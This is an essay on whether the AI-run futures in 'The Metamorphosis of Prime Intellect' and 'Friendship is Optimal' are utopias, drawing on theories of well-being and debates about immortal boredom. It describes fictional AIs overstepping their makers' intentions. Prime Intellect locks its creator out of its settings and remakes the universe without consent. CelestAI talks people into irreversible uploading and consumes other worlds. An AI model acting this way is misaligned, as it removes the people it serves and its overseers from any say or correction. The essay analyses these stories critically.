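# Whether granted-wish AI futures are utopias or horrors

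## The two stories and what readers disagree about

In a granted-wish future, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, reliably gives people what they ask for or what they value. Two works of online fiction describe such futures in detail. Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in the mid-1990s and published it in 2002. The novella *Friendship is Optimal*, by the pseudonymous author Iceman, followed in 2012. In both stories people stop growing old, get more or less whatever they want, and can expect to live that way for as long as the machine runs. Some readers think this is the best thing that could happen to humanity, while others think it is a catastrophe.

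Even readers who agree on every event in the plot disagree about whether the ending is good. Their disagreement is mostly not the result of misreading, and much of it is about old questions of what makes a life go well.

### Prime Intellect and CelestAI

Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, began his novel in 1994 after what he describes as an unusually vivid dream. He wrote it in about fourteen days spread over roughly a year. The discussion site Kuro5hin, where Williams posted essays as "localroger", first published the book in 2002, free online. A print-on-demand edition came later. Kuro5hin closed in 2016, and Williams now hosts the text himself.

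In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the AI Prime Intellect follows the Three Laws of Robotics, which Williams borrows from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. In Williams's version, the First Law forbids a machine to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey humans, unless they order it to harm someone. The Third requires it to protect its own existence where the other two laws permit.

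Prime Intellect's processors use an experimental effect that carries signals faster than light. While working out the physics behind it, Prime Intellect learns to move and rearrange matter at will. The First Law does not let it stand by while people die in a hospital less than two kilometres away. It goes on to abolish sickness, ageing and permanent death, and it rebuilds the universe as data under its own control, which residents call Cyberspace. Almost six centuries later, fourteen trillion people live there, and any of them can have a new body or a private planet by asking. Williams sets one standing limit on wishes, that they must not affect anyone else, but even this can be negotiated with the people concerned. Caroline, one of the oldest residents, hates this existence and eventually finds a way to end it.

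Iceman published the novella on the My Little Pony fan fiction site FIMFiction on 14 November 2012. Iceman also announced it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and thanked the readers there who had helped edit it. The story is short, at under 50,000 words, but it gained a following. Iceman allowed other writers to use the setting, and many did. A fan publisher later printed a collection of fifteen stories by fifteen authors, which is more than 700 pages long (*Ponyfeather Publishing Release*, 2021).

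In the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Hanna, the AI expert who heads the game studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to run it in the character of the show's Princess Celestia. According to the plot summary on the *Friendship is Optimal* page of TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Hanna gives CelestAI a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI invents a way to move human minds into the game permanently and persuades nearly everyone to accept. Society falls apart as the people who kept it running depart, and within a few decades the last human on Earth has died. CelestAI then takes the planet apart to make more computing hardware, and later does the same to other stars and galaxies.

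Arguments about these stories often use a few terms from their plots. *Uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer. In *Friendship is Optimal*, the procedure destroys the original brain, so it is irreversible. Each uploaded person, or small group, lives in a *shard*, a simulated world that CelestAI runs and shapes to fit their values. Many of the ponies they meet there are *created minds*, conscious characters that CelestAI makes to keep them company. Prime Intellect instead converts the whole universe, including everyone in it, so nobody has to move to a separate world.

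*Wireheading* means producing pleasure by stimulating or altering the mind directly, without the activities that would normally cause it. Neither AI does this to everyone. CelestAI has to satisfy whatever people value, and most people value more than pleasant sensations. Some residents in Williams's novel do wirehead themselves, and Williams disapproves of the result. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's ideas, Williams explains that these people no longer count as "existing" in the story, even though they still take up memory and processor time.

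Both AIs work as instructed. Prime Intellect protects and obeys people, and CelestAI satisfies their values. That doesn't quite mean they work as their makers hoped. Williams describes Prime Intellect as under-engineered, with no ethical system of its own and goals that concern only people's immediate desires. Hanna wanted CelestAI to please its customers and bear them no malice, and it does, but she forgot to write any limit that would stop it from consuming the rest of the universe.

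That is why the outcome is open to dispute in a way that extinction is not. If an AI kills everyone, nobody is left for whom the future is going well, and hardly anyone needs an argument to see that something has gone wrong. In these stories the future has residents, and a great many of them are delighted. A critic has to name something they lack, or some wrong that their contentment doesn't make up for. A defender also needs an argument, since it isn't obvious that delight is enough to make a future good.

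### Four questions in one

"Utopia or horror?" combines at least four questions, so two readers who give opposite answers may not be contradicting each other.

Readers disagree partly about what to compare these worlds with. Both futures look impressive next to the present. Nobody in Cyberspace goes hungry, and Caroline arrived there from a nursing home, aged 106, with six kinds of cancer. Both look better still next to extinction, a comparison Iceman builds into the plot. Other people in the story are also building AIs, and one of those machines is about to release a plague that would force every human face into something like a smile. TV Tropes even points to hints that Hanna foresees most of what CelestAI will do and chooses it as the best outcome available.

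But people who call a future a utopia usually mean that it comes close to the best humanity could have had, not just that it is better than a plague. A future could improve enormously on the present and still fall far short of that. In *MLP*, a review of the television series, the essayist Gwern Branwen reports that readers of the novella split about evenly, and gives as a typical reaction that its world would be hell, but better than ours. This reaction is consistent if "hell" compares that world with the best possible future and "better" compares it with today.

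These futures can also be good for some beings and bad for others. Most discussion starts with the residents, since they are the ones getting the wishes. The created minds are easier to overlook. CelestAI designs them to suit somebody else, and if they are conscious, their lives count as much as anyone's. Outsiders fare worst. CelestAI absorbs one alien species because that species happens to fit the definition of "human" in its programming, and it turns species that don't fit into raw material. Prime Intellect destroys distant alien life as a possible threat to humanity. A reader who calls these futures horrific on the aliens' behalf does not really disagree with a reader who would love to live in a shard.

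A reader might also accept the world an AI creates but object to how the AI created it. Prime Intellect remakes the world without asking anyone's permission. Its creator, Lawrence, tries at the last moment to add a rule against using technology on a person's surroundings without consent, but the system rejects the rule because it conflicts with a First Law duty that Prime Intellect is already carrying out. CelestAI must obtain consent before uploading anyone, but it accepts the right words even from someone who barely understands them. These objections are serious, but by themselves they don't show that life in either world is bad, and a pleasant life there wouldn't show that the AI had behaved well.

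The hardest of the four questions is whose values to judge these futures by. The obvious choice is the values of the person whose life it is, but uploading changes that person. CelestAI adjusts people's minds as it uploads them, so that they find ponies attractive and move in their new bodies as if they had always had them. It will change them further if they agree. If an uploaded person later reports being very happy as a pony, how much weight should someone still deciding whether to upload give that report?

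The residents' approval of their lives surely counts for less than it would if the AI had left their minds alone, but it would be odd to give it no weight. Parenthood and emigration also change what people want, and nobody concludes that parents and emigrants have no standing to say how things turned out. Some philosophers would appeal to values on reflection, meaning what a person would value if they knew more, thought for longer and resolved their own inconsistencies. That may be the right standard, but neither the reader nor the resident can check it directly.

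### Three theories of what makes a life go well

We can set aside the aliens and the route and ask only how well the residents' lives go for them. Philosophers call this their *well-being*, meaning what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else, as wealth is. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a scheme that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) still uses it, and even *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against the scheme, describes it as standard.

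*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, which comes from Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure's value depends only on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the consequences with a choice between eighty years as a flourishing human being and life as a barely sentient oyster that feels a faint pleasure for as long as you like. If Bentham is right, you should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. Many people say they never would, though others accept the conclusion.

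A hedonist tends to call a granted-wish future a utopia, and thinks better of it the longer it lasts. On this view, it doesn't matter that a shard is a simulation or that an AI invented one's friends, as long as the pleasure is real. A simple hedonist also has no objection to wireheading. A hedonist who follows John Stuart Mill might, since Mill held that some pleasures, such as those of reading Shakespeare, are better in kind than others.

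Granting people's wishes might not please them, and Williams thinks it often wouldn't. He recalls sitting in casinos with card counters so skilled that they could barely hide their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars an hour changed hands. Completing a task is satisfying, he argues, because it changes the person who completes it, which power alone doesn't do. A hedonist who believed this would rate Prime Intellect's world much lower without giving up any part of hedonism. The casino story is only an anecdote about one kind of gambler, but it shows that the hedonist's verdict depends on a fact about human psychology that neither author can establish by writing a story.

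*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. On these theories, a desire is fulfilled only if the person actually gets what they want. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants the novel to exist and to be their own work, so a perfect hallucination of having written it leaves the desire unfulfilled.

Whether this theory favours the AI depends on which desires count. It seems to at first, because if well-being is getting what you want, a world in which everyone gets what they want could hardly be improved. But if only present desires count, the theory implies that getting whatever you want in a moment of fury is good for you. Most desire theorists therefore look at desires over a whole life, which leaves them open to an objection from Parfit. He describes a free and unlimited drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you crave it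 intensely every morning and suffer if you go without. Taking it up would give you thousands of strong desires, all of them fulfilled, but few people think it would make your life better.

One repair is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. Another is to count only the desires that a person would have if fully informed. Either repair makes the verdict on the two AIs less automatic. Prime Intellect grants immediate requests, which puts the crudest version of the theory into practice. CelestAI pays attention to what people value more deeply, and so comes closer to the refined versions. But it can also reshape those values, and a machine that can choose which desires it will have to fulfil is somewhat like Parfit's drug dealer. Some desires also cannot be fulfilled by granting a wish. A person may want to have managed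 something without help, or to live in a world where nobody is in a position to hand them everything.

*Objective list theories* hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not only because they bring pleasure or fulfil desires. The standard example, which John Rawls made famous, is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she is well informed and free of neurosis, a desire theorist seems bound to say that this is the best life for her, whereas a list theorist can say that she is missing out even if she is content.

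A granted-wish future is most likely to look bad on this theory, because residents could have everything they want and still lack something that matters. Williams's own jacket copy contains a similar complaint, that Caroline can have anything "except the sense that her life has meaning". That complaint is at least partly about how she feels, so a hedonist could make it too. A list theorist could object that residents' lives lack meaning even if they feel fine.

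Still, the theory does not automatically condemn these worlds. The answer depends on what is on the list and whether people can still have those things in the new world. Two people with the same list could disagree about whether friendship with a created mind is friendship, or whether mastering magic is an achievement in a world that an AI has arranged for your benefit. Critics also find it high-handed to tell contented people that their lives are going badly. Some philosophers therefore adopt a hybrid view, on which goods such as friendship or knowledge benefit a person only if they also enjoy or want them. Contentment alone is still not enough for a good life on this view.

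None of these theories covers what an AI may do to people to improve their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about objective lists, noting that someone can hold very demanding views about what is good for people and still forbid all interference with how they choose to live. A reader could consistently believe that CelestAI gives people the best lives anyone has ever had and that it should not have talked them into those lives.

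## Prime Intellect's world without death

Prime Intellect remakes the universe without asking anyone's permission, but afterwards it lets people choose almost everything about how they live. Williams opens the novel some 590 years after this event, which residents call the Change. Prime Intellect will make people younger, change their sex or race, or turn them into animals if they ask. Most people pick a comfortable age and stay at it. They don't need food, though they can eat whatever they like. Some still have children. Timothy, a young man Caroline meets, grew up among orthodox Catholics in an Earthlike world they had designed together, and he signed for his independence at fourteen. There is always a party somewhere, but free drink no longer attracts anyone, so hosts have to offer famous guests or something worth looking at.

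Residents can't die, and Prime Intellect can undo any injury they suffer. They also can't harm one another without consent. Just after the Change, a huge number of people demanded that Prime Intellect punish or eliminate the murderers then alive. It refused because the murderers could no longer hurt anybody. About seven hundred thousand of them are now invited to an annual reunion, hosted by a woman who had been on death row for killing her children.

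Most residents seem content. Williams tells us that Caroline's distaste for Prime Intellect is unusual and that a great many people worship it. But we see Cyberspace mainly through Caroline, who regards it as a sham, spends much of her time with killers, and usually views the contented majority with contempt. Williams describes in detail how a few very unusual people suffer in this world, but says almost nothing about how a typical resident spends the day. That focus is reasonable for a novel, but it gives us little basis for concluding that the other trillions live empty lives.

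### Caroline and the Death Jockeys

Caroline's one real occupation is staging her own death. She is the top-ranked *Death Jockey*, part of a circuit of people who die before an audience and rate each other for daring and invention. Exhibitions are divided into classes, such as "Authentic", which covers only deaths that could have happened before the Change. Many exhibitions are extremely violent, and some are sexual.

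A Death Jockey begins by swearing a Contract, usually for a fixed period such as twelve hours. Prime Intellect then stops listening to that person, who can no longer call for help or make the pain stop. The Contract ends when the time runs out or when the owner of the space calls it off. It also ends at the point of death, when the First Law requires Prime Intellect to restore the person whole.

Caroline once nearly died after having herself handcuffed and dropped into a pit with a rabid dog. The infection damaged her brain so badly that Prime Intellect could not repair it, and it took fifty-six hours to rebuild her from temporary files it had already marked for erasure. Prime Intellect then told her it would stop any future experience that threatened the same kind of damage. She is proud of the episode but annoyed that she can't remember the end.

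Prime Intellect rescued Caroline from a terminal illness. Before the Change, she had spent years in a nursing home in severe pain, while her nurse stole her pain medication to trade for cocaine. She resents Prime Intellect partly because it made her young again without asking, which she still thinks of as a violation. She also feels that nothing it provides is hers. She therefore asks for as little as possible. She builds her muscles by exercise, learns skills that nobody needs, and wears tattoos that a friend cut into her skin with an obsidian blade. When Timothy protests that a staged death is just a game, she answers that this is exactly the problem.

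### The case against Cyberspace

If we put together what Caroline says and does over the novel, her argument runs roughly as follows:

- In Cyberspace, nobody can permanently lose anything.
- If nobody can permanently lose anything, then it doesn't much matter what anyone does.
- If it doesn't matter what anyone does, there is nothing to achieve, only ways of passing the time.
- Nobody can leave.
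- So residents face an endless stretch of time with nothing worth doing in it.

The premise about loss is nearly true of bodies and possessions, but not of everything people care about. Every wish that involves somebody else needs that person's agreement, so a resident can still lose a friend or fail to win a lover. Reputation is also scarce. Caroline cares about her ranking, although she won't admit it, and she would lose her standing if she stopped working to keep it.

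Caroline's story counts against the claim that nothing matters in a world without death. At one of the killers' reunions, a man named Crandall tells her that Prime Intellect has wiped out alien life, and she asks it whether this is true. It replies that 429 worlds had creatures complex enough that they might have learned to use technology, and that it reduced all of them to stored, inactive copies. Caroline is sickened and can't sleep. She spends most of a year getting to Lawrence to accuse him of murder. Whatever else is wrong with her life at this point, she cares about something outside herself, and Prime Intellect's power to heal her has no bearing on it.

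*Technical Background* has a more interesting explanation than the absence of death for what happens to achievement in Prime Intellect's world. Williams points out that primitive technology gets used up. Even a perfect spear eventually breaks, and its maker has to make another. Someone who carves a spear, kills a deer with it and eats the deer can also see how the work led to a full stomach, while a lathe operator who makes parts for cranes may never see a building those cranes put up. Williams thinks people evolved to enjoy work like the spear maker's, and that modern technology replaces it with projects we expect to finish once and for all. Prime Intellect is the last of these projects because it does all the others.

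This seems to at least partly explain why many people dislike their jobs. But the complaint is about work with no visible connection to its results, and a world without death could restore that connection. For example, people who enjoy making spears could live somewhere that spears wear out.

Nobody can leave Prime Intellect's world, and that is a serious fault. People whose religion places the point of life beyond death, as Timothy's parents' religion does, can never get there. But the fault comes from the First Law, not from granting wishes. An AI that gave people what they asked for would let them die if they persistently asked to. Marc Donner of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, quoted by the bookseller Hugendubel, praises the novel for evoking the contradictions in Asimov's laws. On that reading, the novel criticizes a badly specified machine, and the criticism might not apply to a better one.

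Permission to die might not satisfy Caroline. When she later becomes mortal, she tells Lawrence that she wants her new life to last as long as possible. Her complaint is that nothing depends on what she does, which is not quite the same as the philosophers' claim that any endless life must eventually become boring.

### How Caroline and Lawrence bring it down

Lawrence has almost no control over his creation. Prime Intellect locked him out of its settings before the Change, while it was saving Caroline's life, and for nearly six centuries he has been able to look but not change anything. He can see a number called an *Action Potential* for each action Prime Intellect might take. It is the impact of acting divided by the impact of not acting, both measured under one of the Three Laws. If it falls below one, Prime Intellect has to act.

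When Caroline asks to see how the machine works, the Action Potential for reversing the Change stands at 4.6. It has been falling for centuries, partly because the aliens seem more human by comparison as humans get stranger, and partly because of the wireheads. Prime Intellect counts them as human but has doubts. If they are no longer human, the Change has in effect killed them.

Caroline works on those doubts by talking to Prime Intellect. She says she has not been human since the Change, because a human being needs something to fight and work for, and the number drops to 3.8. She says some of the wireheads cannot be saved, and it drops to 3.2. Then she compares wireheading to a black hole: people fall in, nobody comes out, and over an endless future everyone will fall in. In that case the Change will have destroyed more people than it saved. The number settles at 1.12. Lawrence, who has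 been weeping, says he agrees with her, and it falls to 1.002. He then orders Prime Intellect to start finding the pleasure centres in his own brain, and it drops to 0.999.

Caroline brings the number down by about 3.5 in all. Most of that comes from the wireheading argument, and only 0.8 comes from the complaint about purposeless living, which is what the novel is famous for. If each person has the same small chance *p* of becoming a wirehead every year, and nobody ever returns, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so Caroline is right if the future is unlimited. If *p* is one in a million, half of any group will have become wireheads after about 690,000 years.

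But she has to assume that the yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. If people learn from what happened to others, so that the yearly chances add up to a finite total, some people will never fall in, however long they live. The novel has an example of such learning. Contracts originally had no time limit, and an indefinite one led directly to a woman named AnneMarie becoming a wirehead. Prime Intellect now insists on time limits, which make a repeat much less likely.

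AnneMarie's case should also make us wary of Caroline as a witness. Caroline drove AnneMarie insane, and when she did, the Action Potential for reversing the Change fell from 37 to about 12. So some of the evidence that Cyberspace destroys people is harm that Caroline did to AnneMarie.

### What replaces it, and who pays

Lawrence warns Caroline that Prime Intellect does not have the resources to undo the Change. He thinks everything will most likely lock up and nothing will ever happen again. Caroline replies that there is only one way to find out. She also makes a better argument, that Prime Intellect might manage to restart the alien worlds even if it can't restore humanity. Someone who gives the aliens enough weight could think the gamble justified. But this would be a reason to end Cyberspace even if every resident were happy, so it doesn't support the claim that their lives were empty.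 Williams never says in the final chapter whether any aliens revived.

Caroline and Lawrence wake as teenagers on an Earth with plants and animals but no other people and almost no trace of civilization. Lawrence concludes that they are mortal again and that he has killed everyone else. Caroline is overjoyed. Over the next seventy-three years, she teaches Lawrence to live by stone-age methods, leads him on foot from California to Arkansas, and raises a family there.

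The loss is enormous. Fourteen trillion people lived in Cyberspace, most of them apparently glad to be there, and nobody consulted them. Caroline has resented for centuries that Prime Intellect changed her body without asking, yet she does something far worse to everyone else without asking them. She can't defend this by saying they were all wireheads or soon would have been. By her own argument, wireheading was a long-term danger, and people who might have had thousands of good years first have lost them.

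Her descendants suffer as well. Caroline decides to keep nearly all technology from them. She buries the arrowheads they find, to delay the day they start shooting each other. She accepts that some of her children will die because hunting without bows means getting close to dangerous animals. The group leaves newborns who have no hope of survival to the animals. Caroline also insists on incest, because there are no other people to have children with. The first child involved is their twelve-year-old daughter, and Lawrence gives in after arguing against it for more than six years.

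The incest matters to the argument because Caroline wanted a world in which necessity determines what happens, and necessity, or her view of it, now determines what happens to a child. Prime Intellect, for all its faults, would not let a real child near Caroline's murderous friend Fred. A world with real stakes may make choices matter, but it also gives some people power over others who can't escape them.

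### Does Williams side with Caroline?

There is a good case that Roger Williams shares Caroline's view of Cyberspace. The last chapter is much warmer than the rest of the book. Lawrence falls in love, apparently for the first time, and Caroline says that what she called love in Cyberspace had nothing to do with what she feels now. On the day she dies, she tells her daughter that Cyberspace was the worst thing ever because nothing mattered there: "Not pain, not accomplishments, not anything." Nobody in the chapter speaks up for the people who liked it.

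But in her last thoughts, Caroline isn't sure whether the family will survive, and she wonders what it would mean if this way of living fails too. She also thinks that if she could rise from the water as a young girl and go back to her people, she would, because they need her. She has spent six centuries resenting her restored youth, but this wish suggests that she could live with being made young again if somebody needed her afterwards.

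Williams's own statements don't support a simple endorsement either. In *Technical Background* he says that he likes technology and doesn't want to join Caroline and Lawrence in their "paradise" (the quotation marks are his). He writes that the story makes a "profoundly depressing point" about humans and technology, and that he didn't really agree with it in 1994, which is one reason he never tried very hard to publish, but has since come to think it is valid and deserves consideration. He says the book ends with a question and that he doesn't have the answer.

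Williams also offers a reading in which almost none of the loss is real, because Prime Intellect may never have broken and may have staged the whole last chapter. In the essay on the singularity, Williams imagines an unwritten ninth chapter in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace. Prime Intellect would then have been working out how to keep people happy in the long term, having learned that people don't reliably know what they need.

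Evidence within the chapter points the other way. Lawrence notices a ring of light where sunlight bends around the edge of a leaf, a detail that Prime Intellect's simulations leave out unless someone requests it. He infers that he is on the physical Earth. The inference isn't conclusive, since a machine that can add the detail on request could also add it unasked. Williams began a sequel that would more or less settle the matter. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he says that it starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, though he adds that it won't be quite that simple. He has not finished the sequel, so both readings remain open.

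Reviewers tend to admire the book, but they disagree about what goes wrong in its world. The host of one site, introducing a review by Paul Samuel, takes the moral to be that nothing matters once people can do anything and live forever. Samuel calls the novel excellent but attributes more of the problem to Caroline, a "contrary sort" who most wants what she can't have. If Samuel is right, the novel is about a temperament that no world could satisfy for long, and we can't infer much from it about everyone else.

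The blog post *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014) blames the outlook of the author, Williams, for whom life after humanity is cold and meaningless. It contrasts him with the science fiction writer Greg Egan, who imagines whole societies that find meaning without death. Fans at TV Tropes classify Cyberspace as a "Lotus-Eater Machine", after the islanders in Homer whose fruit makes sailors forget about going home. The label fits the wireheads well but not Caroline, who knows exactly where she is and never stops objecting. A reviewer on LibraryThing, a site where members catalogue and review books, describes the world and asks whether it sounds good or like a nightmare.

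Outright defenders of Cyberspace are harder to find among the reviews, perhaps because the novel spends so little time with anyone who is happy there. The best defence is an objection to the plot: if residents can have anything, it is unclear why the bored ones don't ask for a harder life.

### Could residents ask for real limits?

Residents of Cyberspace can largely impose real limits on themselves, and some do. Fred has changed the rules in his own space so that injuries heal only as fast as they would have before the Change, if they heal at all. A Contract goes further. Lawrence tells Caroline that hers remains in force even when she changes her mind partway through, although this brings Prime Intellect close to having to intervene. A resident can therefore arrange to be truly helpless for a while, because some limits last even after the person regrets them.

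Hardship is also available. Lawrence screens his visitors with a challenge he calls the Task, which leaves them naked on a barren island on the far side of a small planet. Caroline gets hungry there, because she now has to eat to stay in the game. The sun nearly burns her to death, and she has to swim about a kilometre to a wrecked spaceship to find food. Lawrence expects successful visitors to repair the ship's computer and fly. Caroline refuses on principle, builds an outrigger canoe out of scrap, and travels six thousand kilometres in 186 days, rowing much of the way.

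Caroline's journey looks very like an achievement. If she had failed, she would have been thrown out of the Task and lost months of work, but she would not have died. A marathon runner can also stop at any point and take a taxi, and nobody thinks that this makes finishing worthless. It seems to matter more that Caroline had a reason beyond the journey itself, which was to confront Lawrence about the aliens. The staged deaths have no such purpose, which may be why they leave her empty.

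Caroline might answer that a limit you have asked for is still a choice, and she wants to be rid of choices. In her first weeks on the empty Earth, she tells Lawrence that she is happy because the road leads in only one direction. But she says this just after announcing that she wants to walk to Arkansas. They could have stayed where they were and lived long, comfortable lives, but she chooses a dangerous journey to give them something to do. Later she withholds the bow and arrow to keep life hard. So apparently a limit can still count for her even if it is optional.

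No resident can arrange a permanent loss, because Prime Intellect won't risk one again after the rabies incident. Anyone who believes that a life matters only if death is a real possibility will therefore find every requested hardship inadequate. This complaint is much narrower than the claim that people in Cyberspace have nothing to do. It also leaves Caroline's case puzzling, because at the end she would gladly have been young again.

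A bored resident might also ask to forget. Williams argues that people who live forever and keep growing must "un-grow" from time to time, or they will run out of room, and he suggests a gradual forgetting or a periodic reset. Prime Intellect might not cooperate. It is reluctant to interfere with people's brains, and when Caroline lost the memory of her death from rabies, it called its own conduct negligent. But it will stimulate a particular neuron if someone tells it which one, so a determined resident could perhaps have a memory removed the same way, without Prime Intellect having to work out what the memory was.

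Suppose a resident could ask for seventy years of stone-age life and also ask to forget having asked. If the staged reading is correct, she would get what Caroline has in the last chapter, except that Caroline never agreed to it. Williams expects Caroline to be furious when she wakes up, and she would have good reason. A resident who had consented would not have that grievance, but she would still be missing something if she had wanted her life to actually be at risk, and not just to feel that it was. Caroline seems to want the actual risk. She tells her daughter that her last tattoos are the ones that matter because she will die with them, which isn't true if Prime Intellect is waiting to restore her.

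## Whether endless life must become boring: the Makropulos case

Most residents of Cyberspace don't share Caroline's complaint that nothing depends on what they do. But a well-known argument by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (not the novelist Roger Williams) implies that they will lose interest in life anyway, if they live long enough. He made the argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), using an example from a play by Karel Čapek.

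The heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a court physician who tried out an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. When the play begins, she is 342 and a celebrated singer. Her body has stopped ageing, but she has become cold and indifferent. She says that singing and silence come to the same thing in the end. Another dose would give her three hundred more years, but she refuses it and dies.

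Elina is only one person, and her circumstances are unusual, so her boredom is weak evidence about endless life in general. She has lived under a series of false names, among people who grow old and die while she doesn't, and that might wear anyone down. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin also find it odd that three centuries should be enough to exhaust a person's interest in everything. But Bernard Williams doesn't rest his case on Elina's circumstances, because he thinks anyone with a human character would eventually lose interest in life as she did.

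### The dilemma

Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A *conditional desire* matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. You may want dinner tonight, but that gives you no reason to be alive tonight. A *categorical desire*, such as wanting to see your daughter grow up or to finish a book, gives you a reason to go on living. Most people have several categorical desires, and they would have to lose most of them before life seemed pointless.

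Williams therefore thinks that death is usually bad for us, since it prevents us from getting what we categorically want. His objection is to living without end. We can set it out as follows:

1. A person has reason to want a future life only if it offers some hope to the categorical desires she has now.
2. Over an endless life, her character either stays much the same or changes without limit.
3. If it stays much the same, only a limited range of things can matter to her, and she will eventually exhaust them.
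4. Once she has exhausted them, she will have no categorical desires left, and she will be permanently bored.
5. If her character changes without limit, the later person's desires will have too little to do with her present ones to give her a reason to want that life.
6. So she has no reason to want to live for ever.

Premise 5 doesn't depend on the later person being somebody else. Williams thinks having the same body could be enough to make her the same person, but he also requires that the future appeal to her as she is now. Fischer calls this further condition *attractiveness*.

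Premise 3 is hard to believe if it means that the world will run out of things worth doing. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016) offers a better version, in which a person runs out of things she can take a real interest in, given her character and what she has already done. She can't create an interest just by noticing that she needs one. For example, taking up oil painting purely to have a reason to live another century doesn't make someone care about painting.

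Gorman also specifies how severe the boredom in premise 4 must be. A mathematician who is sick of numbers after seven hours will probably be fine the next day. Elina is bored with everything and won't recover, and on this reading she is right that nothing left could interest her. Fischer had asked why an immortal life must be absorbing at every moment, when everyone puts up with dull afternoons in an ordinary one. On Gorman's version, an immortal can have any number of dull afternoons, provided she still has something to care about afterwards.

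A superintelligent AI could presumably delete boredom, but that wouldn't satisfy Williams. He describes this kind of boredom as "almost perceptual", a response to how little the person's surroundings now offer her. If that is right, deleting it would leave her as badly off as before and unable to notice. A hedonist would say that she is much better off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, agrees with Williams at least that people should want to keep boredom.

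### Pleasures and projects that last

Fischer's "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) is the best-known reply. He points out that some pleasures are *self-exhausting*. If you climb a mountain to prove to yourself that you can, you have no reason to do it twice. Others are *repeatable*, such as good food, music and sex. You would tire of any of them if you had nothing else, but nobody has to live that way. According to a summary on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer sees no good reason why people should ever stop enjoying such pleasures, as long as they space them sensibly. The philosopher Corliss Lamont gave the example of water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years.

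Lamont's example shows that repetition alone doesn't produce boredom, but it is less clear that such a pleasure gives anyone a reason to live. I want water if I am going to be thirsty, but I don't stay alive in order to drink it. Tanyi and Karlander (2013) make a related objection in *Immortal Curiosity*. They argue that to look forward to a pleasure, I only have to expect to feel it. It needn't have anything to do with what I care about now, so they conclude that pleasure can't meet the attractiveness condition. This seems right about water but too hasty about music, since a love of Bach can be a large part of someone's character.

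Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin appeal not only to pleasure but also to projects directed at other people and at the world, such as curing diseases, writing novels and keeping up friendships. They think pessimists picture these projects as books in a huge but finite library, but people keep writing new books. Shelly Kagan, a pessimist, imagines someone who meets an unsolved mathematics problem after a million years of doing mathematics and can't bring himself to care. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that we don't go to art or to friends only for new information, so we can't use them up by learning all we can from them. It would be very strange to say that, after having many friends, you had got everything there was to get out of friendship.

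This is persuasive about friendship, but some of their examples don't apply in a granted-wish world. They rely heavily on medicine, where new diseases keep appearing, but Prime Intellect has abolished disease. An AI that solves every practical problem gives an immortal time to pursue projects, but it also takes away many of the projects that could have kept her going.

The pursuit of knowledge may be less likely to end in boredom. The scientist in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) wants to discover how the universe works, and it is hard to imagine her finishing. Tanyi and Karlander defend Williams against most of his critics, but they also think that curiosity defeats his argument. They prefer the curiosity of someone who wants to see what happens next to that of someone who collects facts, because collecting facts might crowd out the rest of a person's character,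 while someone who wants to see how things turn out can stay much as she is.

Even then, something worth watching has to happen. As an example of a lasting project, Jeremy Wisnewski describes a man who wants to master every musical instrument and can start again whenever someone invents a new one. Gorman replies that the new instrument would have to be interestingly different. A trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably won't revive the interest of a man who has mastered the trumpet. Gorman accepts that some people may have inexhaustible desires, such as the desire to improve themselves. So Elina's fate isn't inevitable, but Gorman thinks nobody has good reason to count on escaping it.

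Mitchell-Yellin later thought that both sides were wrong to concentrate on desires. Once I have bought the watch I wanted, it makes no sense to keep wanting to get it, but I can keep *valuing* it, which involves thinking it good, caring what happens to it and wanting to look after it. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), Mitchell-Yellin concludes that getting what she wants is a much smaller threat to an immortal than outliving the things she values.

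A powerful AI could remove that threat by preserving whatever people value. But Mitchell-Yellin also considers an owner who learns from a trustworthy oracle that his watch will be safe forever, and so no longer needs to stay alive to protect it or check on it. Prime Intellect comes close to being that oracle for everything its residents own, though it can't preserve a marriage without the two people in it.

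### What kind of boredom?

In *Immortality without boredom* (2009), the philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa accept more of the dilemma than Fischer does. They allow that an immortal with a fixed character would get bored, but deny that this would make her life meaningless. They distinguish *situational boredom*, the tedium of repeating a particular experience, from *habitual boredom*, a lack of interest in life as a whole. Repetition explains the first, but Elina's coldness and withdrawal are signs of the second, and they see no reason why the first must lead to the second.

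They support this with psychological research that distinguishes the passing state of boredom from *boredom proneness*, a lasting trait that varies from person to person. People who score high on the trait tend to be less satisfied with their lives and to have more trouble finding meaning in them. If habitual boredom depends largely on temperament, then Elina's boredom may come from her temperament rather than the length of her life, and a cheerful person might repeat the same experiences for a very long time without becoming discouraged.

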